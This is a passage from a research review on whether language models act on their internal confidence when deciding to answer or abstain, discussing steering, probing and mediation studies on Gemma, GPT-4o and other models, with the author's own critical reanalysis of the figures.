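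The decision reduced the error of the predictions in all 16 combinations of model and condition, by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. These models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities lacked, whereas GPT-5-nano failed to use information that its stated confidence contained. Random variation might explain some of this, because a stated probability and a decision could be two imprecise expressions of a single belief, which together would be more informative than either alone. Decisions also generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with only one clear exception among the 16 combinations.

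A larger gap appeared in simple strategic games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeatedly against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. They used a probe to estimate those probabilities from each model's hidden states, then calculated the best reply to the estimates. In about 95% of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. Replying to the probabilities the models stated when asked would also have earned more.

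This is good evidence that the models chose badly, but weaker evidence that they ignored their beliefs. In the sample game that Sobotka and colleagues give, one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so a player can choose well without any belief about the opponent. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out the calculation.

### Why the results differ

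Differences between the models tested explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder found high consistency only in the most capable models, and most of the models Pal and colleagues tested date from 2024. Stronger models also had smaller gaps in Yamin and colleagues' experiment. But capability doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models Pal and colleagues tested and was sometimes less consistent than much weaker ones.

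Reasoning can also bring a model's actions closer to its beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model navigate a grid with walls and a locked door. They estimated where the model believed it was and which positions it preferred, then measured how much worse its moves were than the best move given those estimates. This gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The absolute sizes mean little, because the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

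Reasoning can also create an apparent gap between a model's belief and its action. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A researcher who takes the belief from one run and the action from another may therefore see a gap even if belief and action agree within each run.

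Another difference is what the belief is about. The evidence about a patient is in the prompt and stays the same for all 16 questions. A model's confidence in its own answer is about something it may not have produced yet and might not produce again. Smolin and Wilder's result therefore shows that capable models act consistently on beliefs about the world, but not whether they do the same with confidence in their own answers. This difference can't explain the betting results of Pal and colleagues, though, because those bets were also on events in the world.

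The biggest difference is probably that Smolin and Wilder's main analysis measures whether a model's actions are predictable, while Wang and colleagues measured whether they are well chosen. Suppose a model should act only when it is at least 90% sure but acts whenever it is at least 20% sure. An observer who has seen some of its actions can predict the rest from its confidence, but the model will often act when it shouldn't. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis estimates each threshold from the model's own behavior, so a wrong threshold doesn't reduce the concordance. Wang and colleagues used the correct threshold, so the same model would have scored badly.

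Smolin and Wilder checked whether models acted at the probability thresholds they were given, and the strongest model did fairly well. But those thresholds ranged only from 5% to 33%, so the study didn't test whether a model will hold back until it is nearly certain, which is where Wang and colleagues found the worst failures.

A model's actions can also match beliefs that are badly wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a version of chess in which players can secretly make another piece royal and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Each turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and stated which opposing piece it thought was royal. In 62 cases it captured a piece it considered at least 50% likely to be royal, and it was right once. This may be partly because players leave ordinary pieces open to capture more often than royal ones. These captures could still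 pass a test that checks only whether a model's actions match its stated beliefs.

### Choices and common causes

None of these choices proves that confidence caused the decision. Ackerman's controls cover only the measured features of a question, and an unmeasured feature might affect both the model's confidence and its choice. Smolin and Wilder's latent variable has the same limitation. For example, a patient's age might separately raise the stated probability and make the model more likely to order a test, and a single latent variable would still predict both.

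Wording alone can also shift these decisions. *Nudgeability* (2026) compared how confident and doubtful language affected whether models answered or delegated. Across 18 experiments on open models, the median difference in delegation was 20.6 percentage points, but the problems on which decisions changed were only weakly related to what the models could solve unaided. A model can therefore become more willing to answer without becoming more likely to answer correctly. Testing whether a model's own confidence can also shift its decisions requires an intervention such as the steering by Kumaran and colleagues.

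## Changing the signal inside the model and watching the decision

Choice experiments can't rule out that something else causes both a model's confidence and its decision. Researchers with access to the model's activations can avoid this problem by asking the same question twice and changing an internal signal the second time. If the model answered the first time but abstains the second, changing the signal caused it to abstain. The researchers still have to show that the signal was confidence and not something closer to the decision, such as an inclination to answer.

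### Recognizing a name

Early experiments of this kind studied something simpler than confidence: whether a model recognizes the person or thing in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many features, to look for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

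They found features for known names and features for unknown names, and the best ones worked for all four types of name. A known-name feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine", which doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature was also active more often on songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the 2-billion-parameter chat model with these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of them. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced refusals sharply.

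The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also about twice as large as the hidden state, which may put a model into a state that no ordinary question would produce. The steering therefore shows that the feature can control refusals, but is weaker evidence of how much the feature normally controls them. Removing the direction is better evidence, because it takes away a signal that the model usually has.

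Steering also interfered with the model's ability to retrieve facts. Some of Gemma's attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another, retrieve facts from the last token of a name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the name. The steered model may therefore have refused partly because it could no longer retrieve the fact.

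In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to it, and it apologized and declined to answer. Features linked to being unable to answer appear to be active by default when a user asks Haiku a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress these default features, and the model answers. Strengthening the familiar-name features on the Batkin question made Haiku name an apparently random sport.

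This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Familiarity is often a good guide to whether the model can answer, but like the feeling of knowing in people, it differs from confidence in a particular answer.

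The Anthropic study used only a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to be strong to have much effect. Activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Where the signal comes from

A model might use separate machinery to judge whether it knows something, or its confidence might come from the same process that finds the answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested these possibilities on eight Llama and Gemma models. Like Kadavath and colleagues, the researchers estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, but they used a probe on the last layer and left the model unchanged.

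One experiment erased the name in a question by setting the numbers that represent it to zero, then restored the hidden state from a normal run at one location at a time. If the same machinery produces the answer and the confidence, each restoration should recover the same fraction of the lost probe confidence as of the lost probability of the right answer. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation. Another experiment switched off one component at a time. The components that mattered most for accuracy also tended to matter most for the probe, and this overlap exceeded chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

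These results fit a first-order account, in which confidence comes from the evidence for the answer. However, the probe read the model's last layer, so almost anything that disrupts the answer will also disrupt the probe. The experiments give some indication of where a confidence signal arises, but they don't test whether it affects a decision, because the models had no option to abstain.

### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

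Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that directly in four phases. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. They prompted all four to reply with a single number, although DeepSeek tended to write more.

In the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues made the models answer every question and recorded the rescaled probability of the chosen option, which they call calibrated confidence. In the second phase, they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They used confidence from the first phase to predict abstention in the second, because any probability given to abstaining leaves less for the answers. A low probability for the best answer in the second phase might therefore only reflect that the model is about to abstain.

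GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly in the second phase, and abstained on the other 56.6%. The researchers modeled its decisions as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a + b × confidence + c × difficulty))),

where difficulty is the share of 20 earlier runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a high value means an easy question. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Once the model included confidence, difficulty added almost nothing.

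They also tried to predict abstention from the question's wording and from how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. With all the predictors on the same scale, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other. But these controls were fairly crude. The wording measures captured only 23% of the variation in the representations they came from, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions.

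GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. This is its implicit threshold, since the prompt didn't specify one. (The coefficients reported for a simpler statistical model, which uses only confidence as a predictor, give 56%, so the figure depends on the statistical model used.) The implicit thresholds were about 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. The change from answering to abstaining was gradual. With a threshold of 77%, GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time when its confidence was 97%.

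Confidence was the best of the measured predictors, but it left much of the behavior unexplained. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, confidence alone scored 0.11 for GPT-4o, and all the predictors together scored 0.14.

The prompt may have contributed to this. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model that followed this warning might abstain because all four options looked wrong, rather than because it was unsure which one was right.

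Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, and so few abstentions are hard to model. Their finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstain more often. But models that almost always answer, as GPT-5-nano did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, are the most likely to have a confidence signal that they don't use.

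### Steering Gemma toward and away from answering

The third phase needed access to activations, so Kumaran and colleagues used only Gemma. For 500 of the questions, they added their confidence vector, or its opposite, to the hidden state at one layer. At the strongest setting, the vector was about 6% of the usual size of a hidden state, compared with roughly 200% for the recognition features in Gemma 2. The confidence vector is therefore much less likely to have pushed the model far outside its normal range.

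Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The effect was largest at layer 31, about halfway through the network. Steering toward high confidence also raised the probability of the best real answer and lowered the probability of abstaining.

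The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate quantity. They attributed 67% of steering's effect to changes in the model's confidence and 26% to changes in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence. The result hardly changed when they controlled for question difficulty.

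The analysis also found a direct effect outside both routes, equal to about 39% of the total effect, so the three percentages add up to more than 130%. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects need not add up to the total in this kind of model. The two routes therefore can't be said to leave only 7% unexplained.

### Was it confidence that they changed?

The experiment shows that a state inside Gemma affects whether it abstains. It is less clear that this state is confidence, because the steering vector came from trials in which the model could already abstain. To choose those trials, the researchers ranked questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. In the high group, these probabilities averaged 0.64 and 0.12. In the low group, they averaged 0.29 and 0.27, so the model had been close to abstaining on many of these questions.

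The vector therefore points from "nearly abstained" to "clearly answered". It probably contains some information about confidence, since the groups also differed in how probable the best answer was. But it may also contain a direct tendency to choose or avoid the fifth option, so adding the vector could change how often the model abstains even if the model doesn't use its confidence to decide. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector this way because steering usually works best when the vector comes from the setting where it will be used.

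The mediation analysis has a similar problem. Let A be the probability of the best answer and S the probability of abstaining, both without steering, and let A' and S' be the same probabilities with steering. The main intermediate quantity is

M = (A' - A) - (S' - S).

Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever S' was greater than A', which happens exactly when M is less than S - A. Without steering, A averaged 0.37 and S averaged 0.25. A question with these values would switch from an answer to an abstention if M fell below -0.12. Steering changed M by about 0.11 per unit of strength, so two units toward low confidence would lower M by about 0.22, more than enough to cause the switch.

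Once the starting probabilities are known, M determines the decision, so we would expect M to account for most of the effect, as it does, even if the vector had nothing to do with confidence. For example, a vector that only made the token "5" more likely would raise S', lower A', and produce a large effect through the "confidence" route.

In the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study, when GPT-4o could abstain, the probability of its top answer other than abstaining had a correlation of -0.91 with abstention. They concluded that this probability already reflected the decision, so they used confidence from the first phase instead. The mediation analysis, however, uses probabilities measured while abstaining was an option.

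Another result suggests that something besides the measured confidence affects abstention. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's hidden states just before it answered in the first phase, when it couldn't abstain. These states helped predict which questions it would later skip, with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for both calibrated and stated confidence. They leave open whether the extra information is a better measure of confidence than those two or something else.

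A cleaner experiment would build the vector from the first phase, when the model had no way to abstain, by contrasting confident and unconfident answers. If that vector also changed abstention in the second phase, a tendency to choose the fifth option couldn't explain the result. It would also help to compare the vector with random vectors of the same size, since the reported comparison is with no steering.

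### Telling the models where to set the threshold

The fourth phase changed the rule for answering without altering the activations. The prompt told the models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Otherwise they were to choose option 5, which now meant asking a more knowledgeable model for advice.

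All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and less when their confidence in the first phase had been high. Kumaran and colleagues summarized each model's behavior with a line,

threshold at which it answers half the time = scale × confidence + shift,

with confidence in percent. A model that followed the instructions perfectly and had well-calibrated confidence would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. The last two columns show how well the threshold alone, and then the threshold and confidence together, account for the decisions, again on a measure of fit from 0 to 1.

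| Model | Scale | Shift | Answers half the time at 80% confidence if the threshold is | Fit with threshold alone | Fit with confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | -97.6 | 46% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | -52.3 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | -8.5 | 76% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 0.34 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o was very cautious. At 80% confidence it should answer whenever the threshold is below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. According to its line, it would also abstain half the time at 54% confidence when the threshold was close to zero, even though the prompt told it to answer almost everything. DeepSeek's line is the closest to the ideal, but its decisions were the least predictable of the four.

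Raising the threshold by ten points increased GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about one percentage point. By comparison, students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study gained 12 points when the penalty for a mistake rose tenfold.

Gemma's results depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. This choice made a large threshold effect almost certain. They did not select for a link between confidence and abstention, so the result for confidence is more trustworthy, but confidence added little to the fit for Gemma.

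Gemma's confidence in the first phase was the same whichever prompt came later, yet it followed instructions to abstain when they were worded one way and nearly ignored them when they were worded another. A model can therefore have a confidence signal and be able to act on a threshold, but fail to do so because of how a request is phrased.

This phase is good evidence that models can follow instructions to abstain more or less readily. It is weaker evidence that confidence causes the decision, because the researchers changed the threshold but only measured confidence. As in the second phase, something else could have affected both confidence and abstention.

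### Answering more without choosing better

Steering changed how often Gemma answered, but had much less effect on how often its answers were right. With the strongest steering toward low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest steering toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right.

Right answers rose from about 20% of all questions to about 50%, while answered questions rose by 59.5 percentage points. The additional answers were therefore right an estimated 51% of the time, compared with 59% for the questions Gemma answered even when pushed toward low confidence. If the vector had made Gemma act as if it were less sure of everything, and its confidence were a good guide to correctness, it should have been right much more often on the questions it still answered than on the ones it dropped.

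This is partly a monitoring problem. On the test questions, Gemma's calibrated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63, so even a model that followed it strictly could not have been very selective.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they strengthened individual components in ten models. To find the components that affect whether a model begins an answer or an "I don't know", they first gave each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They then trained the gates to favor answering on answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. They counted a component as relevant if its gate stayed closed when pushed open or stayed open when pushed closed. About 5% of the components in a typical model met this test.

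The commitment-promoting components act mostly in earlier layers, while the abstention-promoting components tend to act later. The proposed explanation is that the earlier components push the model toward answering, and the later ones are often too weak to reverse this.

The order of the components probably matters less than this account suggests. The model's preference for answering is approximately the sum of contributions from all its components, so a late contribution counts as much as an early one of the same size. A late component can also use everything the earlier layers have computed. The problem seems to be that the contributions toward abstaining are too small.

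The researchers then strengthened each group up to threefold and counted two kinds of error.

| Components strengthened | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% | 61.6 |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% | 62.8 |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% | 61.2 |

In both cases, one type of error fell and the other rose by almost the same amount. The components clearly influence the decision, but strengthening them mainly moved the cut-off and did not help the models tell answerable from unanswerable questions. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even strengthening the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions.

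Removing components had a different effect. Without the commitment-promoting ones, the models became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Their AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. The models also switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, although removing components that promote commitment should have made them abstain more. These components evidently carry information about whether a question is answerable and don't just push the model to answer.

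These experiments concern questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to answer them. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to ordinary questions, so their results may not apply to a model's confidence that a particular answer is right.

### How much of the signal the models used

When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a surprisingly small improvement. Skipping the same number at random would have left its accuracy at about 63.7%.

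How much better could it have done by answering only the questions on which its confidence was highest? Kumaran and colleagues don't make this comparison, so what follows is a separate calculation from their published figures. It assumes that confidence scores for right and wrong answers, on some suitable scale, follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in units of their standard deviation, is then

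d = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. Once d is known, the cut-off follows from the share of questions the model answered, which was 43.4%.

The fairer comparison uses GPT-4o's AUROC on the questions in the experiment, which was 0.746. That gives a d of 0.94, and answering the top 43.4% of the questions would then give an accuracy of about 82%. The main text gives an AUROC of 0.90, which would raise d to 1.81 and the accuracy to about 94%, but that figure appears to come from the separate set of 1,000 questions that the researchers used to rescale the probabilities.

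The same calculation is possible for the other three models. Some accuracy and coverage figures in the supplement don't match the reported counts of right, wrong and skipped questions, so the table uses figures recalculated from those counts.

| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy when forced to answer | Accuracy on chosen questions | Estimated accuracy if ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
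| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 63.7% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 56.2% | 65.8% | 71.4% | 78% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 18.0% | 67.7% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.8% | 55.1% | 57.1% | 60% |

By this estimate, the models achieved about 30% to 50% of the improvement that their own token probabilities allowed. GPT-4o had the most informative confidence of the four and used it least. If its answers had stayed the same in both phases, it would have kept about 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Ranking by confidence would have kept about 56% of the right ones and 22% of the wrong ones.

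The estimate is rough because real confidence scores don't follow perfect bell curves and GPT-4o's preferred answer changed between the two phases on 18% of the questions. Gemma's gain of two percentage points is also small and could be largely due to chance. But GPT-4o's shortfall is 13 points, and these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

This is partly because the models' thresholds were so gradual. GPT-4o abstained on many questions where its confidence was high and answered many where it was low, which wastes information just as adding random noise to the confidence score would. Its decisions also depended on other signals, including its stated confidence, which separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance.

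A developer could recover much of the loss without changing the model by applying a strict cut-off to its token probabilities. This works for multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single token. It is harder when a model writes long answers or carries out a series of actions, because no single probability measures whether the result is right.

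## What the confidence signal tracks: correctness, consistency or readiness to answer

A developer who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask the model how confident it is, but the two measures agree only loosely. Kumaran and colleagues collected both in their abstention study before the models had the option to abstain. They measured verbal confidence by showing each model the question and its own answer in a new prompt and asking it to pick one of ten phrases to describe its confidence.

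| Model | AUROC for correctness, verbal confidence | AUROC for correctness, token probabilities | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

In most of the models, verbal confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it helped predict which questions the models later skipped, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, difficulty and wording. Those other predictors together scored 0.12 to 0.19 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1, and adding verbal confidence raised the score by 0.035 to 0.064. Adding token probabilities to a prediction that already included verbal confidence raised the score by 0.031 to 0.087. Both measures also improved the prediction when the prompt set an explicit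 threshold, although for DeepSeek verbal confidence added only 0.002.

The models' decisions therefore follow something in the verbal report that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

### Three readings of the signal

The language model may evaluate its answer separately after choosing it, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. Verbal confidence would then reflect some evidence that the token probabilities don't. Combining the two should separate right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities alone, and the language model should sometimes detect its own errors.

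Alternatively, the model may have a single first-order signal, the strength of its evidence for the answer, which both measures capture imperfectly. This would explain why each measure improves predictions based on the other, as long as their errors differ. But if verbal confidence is the poorer guide to correctness, it should also be the poorer guide to abstention, to about the same degree.

Finally, the confidence a model reports may reflect its disposition to stand by an answer or withhold it, which Kumaran calls commit-readiness. If so, verbal confidence should follow the model's decisions more closely than correctness. It should also fall when mistakes have worse consequences, because the consequences affect how willing a model should be to answer but not how likely it is to be right.

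### Before and after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues used probes to look for the source of both measures in Gemma 3's hidden state at the last token before its answer, when the model had read the question and the options. The probes explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence (R² = 0.39) and 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence (R² = 0.58). The best probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for predicting correctness from token probabilities.

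What the correctness probe detected beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51). So there was no sign that Gemma abstained because it had better, unreported knowledge of whether it was right. But its hidden states still contained the extra information about abstention described earlier after the researchers controlled for the probabilities of all four options.

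They conclude that each measure captures part of a single, richer representation of confidence. The result doesn't establish this, because two separate signals could both be read from the same hidden state. The probe also left 61% of the variation in verbal confidence unexplained.

Verbal confidence seems to form mostly after the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 3 with trivia questions, each followed by the model's own short answer, a line break and a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

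The researchers replaced Gemma's internal state at the line break with its state from a different question. A state from a high-confidence question raised Gemma's rating of a low-confidence answer, and the reverse swap lowered its rating of a high-confidence answer. To control for the disruption caused by swapping, the researchers also swapped states between questions with similar confidence. Gemma had therefore already formed something like a confidence rating before it reached the request.

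They also blocked the model from passing information between particular tokens. Blocking information from the question and answer to the final token changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking information from the line break to the final token changed up to 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between.

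Changing the state just before the answer did not affect the ratings. Six summaries of the token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the state at the line break explained at least 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues see this as support for a second-order evaluation.

The timing fits a second-order evaluation, since a model can't evaluate an answer before it has one. But the prompt supplied the answer, so changing the model's state before the answer couldn't change the answer it then read, and the model may have estimated the strength of its evidence again after reading it. A second-order evaluation should also help detect mistakes, but the ratings predicted correctness less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

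### Standing by an answer already given

Kumaran directly tested whether a model's verbal confidence follows the correctness of its answer or its later decision to give or withhold that answer. The model first answered a question, and a separate prompt asked for its confidence in the answer. A third prompt then showed the model its answer and asked whether to send it to a user or say "I don't know". The first two prompts didn't mention abstaining.

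For each confidence measure, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting abstention. In four models that answered without written reasoning, on two question sets, the median difference was 0.13 for confidence stated in phrases, 0.20 for confidence stated as a number, and 0.02 for token probabilities. The pattern held with a less cautious prompt, which cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on one question set from 72% to 35%.

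Four reasoning models gave similar results: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B. On four question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, verbal confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16.

Verbal confidence predicted abstention much better than its weak link with correctness would suggest, which is evidence against a single signal with two independent sources of error. However, the confidence prompt and the decision prompt both show the model its earlier answer, in nearly the same words. If the model reassesses its evidence when it reads that answer, the new assessment would affect both the rating and the decision. It wouldn't affect the token probabilities, which come from a prompt in which the model hasn't answered yet.

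The second-order reading also fits poorly with the results from models that answered without reasoning. Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could predict, and the remainder ranked right answers above wrong ones with a median AUROC of 0.49, about chance. If these models did evaluate their answers separately, the evaluation added no information about correctness beyond the token probabilities. In the reasoning models, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where both were available. This comparison is less fair, because a single token's probability misses much of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

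Stated confidence may not be a model's best indicator of whether it is correct. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to rate seven things after each task, including their effort, ability and confidence. Across 38 tasks, the best single rating, usually effort or ability, predicted failure with an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did. Choosing the best of seven ratings exaggerates this advantage somewhat. Still, the result resembles Koriat's finding that students treated the effort they had made as a sign of difficulty.

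### Readiness or a shared mistake

A signal can predict decisions better than correctness and still be an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold, its confidence will predict its decisions very well, however often that confidence is wrong. Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of verbal confidence V:

V = T + e

V = T + D

T is the model's evidence that its answer is right, e is noise, and D is a readiness to answer. Neither e nor D is related to correctness. In both accounts, the model abstains when V is low. Kumaran used token probabilities as a stand-in for T and examined the part of V they did not explain. This remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of about 0.65 but did not predict correctness. Kumaran argues that noise should predict neither, so the remainder must be readiness.

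But the two equations have the same form, so if the model abstains when V is low, the noise in V will cause abstentions just as D would. Suppose T and e follow bell curves of equal width and the model abstains on half the questions. By a separate calculation, e alone would then predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.50.

The result rules out slips that occur only while the model is writing its rating, because they can't affect a decision made in a separate prompt. But a stable misjudgment, which recurs whenever the model reads the same question and answer, would affect both the rating and the decision. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study showed the same pattern on deceptive questions, where their confidence tracked their decisions far better than it tracked correctness. The obvious explanation is that they were wrong about what they knew, not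 that they were rating their willingness to answer.

In a few cases the remainder was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with AUROCs as low as 0.40. Kumaran considers this especially hard to explain if the remainder is an estimate of correctness. But such an estimate could also be higher for wrong answers if it were systematically mistaken, as it is in people who are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

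A better test would raise the penalty for mistakes and ask for confidence again. If stated confidence fell while accuracy stayed the same, it would partly reflect readiness to answer. Kumaran changed the wording of the abstention prompt but had collected the confidence ratings separately, so the study doesn't test this. In the penalty experiment, GPT-5-nano stated only moderate confidence while answering almost everything, which is some evidence that stated confidence doesn't reflect readiness alone. Readiness could still influence which answers get higher ratings.

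### Directions in Gemma's activations

Kumaran also trained probes on the hidden state just after the answer, before the model saw the abstention prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 27B were 0.95 and 0.64. In both models the two probes used nearly orthogonal directions, with cosine similarities of -0.01 and -0.025. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

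Kumaran concludes that the model's state after it answers mainly tracks whether it will commit to that answer. The difference in AUROC is weak evidence for this. The model makes the decision itself, and the later prompt repeats the same question and answer, so whatever determines the decision is likely to be readable from the model, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have learned.

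The right angle is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly orthogonal, and noise in a weak correctness probe pushes the angle even closer to 90 degrees. Gemma 4's decisions to abstain were also only weakly related to correctness. It abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, the smallest difference among the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set.

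Another comparison gives some evidence for a single signal. Kumaran made one vector from answers with high and low verbal confidence, and another from answers with high and low token probabilities. Their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, but about 0.80 in Gemma 3, where the two measures therefore reflect largely the same direction. All three confidence measures together predicted Gemma 3's abstention with an AUROC of only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the probe, so its confidence reports also convey little of what determines its decisions.

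Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 with the part of the verbal-confidence vector that was orthogonal to the token-probability vector. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering with the part specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained.

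Both vectors came from answers the model gave before it could abstain, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment on Gemma 3, whose vector may have pushed the model directly towards the abstention option. The new result strengthens the case that states linked to confidence affect decisions. But Kumaran compared steering with no steering, not with random vectors of the same size, and chose the smallest steering strength that had a reliable effect (12% of the usual size of the hidden state). The experiment also can't show what the verbal-confidence vector represents, because a lower estimate of correctness and a lower readiness to answer would both make the model abstain more.

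### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that when training rewards a model only for predicting whether it will be right, its confidence becomes an estimate of correctness on familiar kinds of question but not on unfamiliar ones. They trained ten small open models, each with a probe on its last layer, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, with accuracy defined as the probability the model gives to the right option.

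They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answer probabilities are:

consistency = 1 - H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

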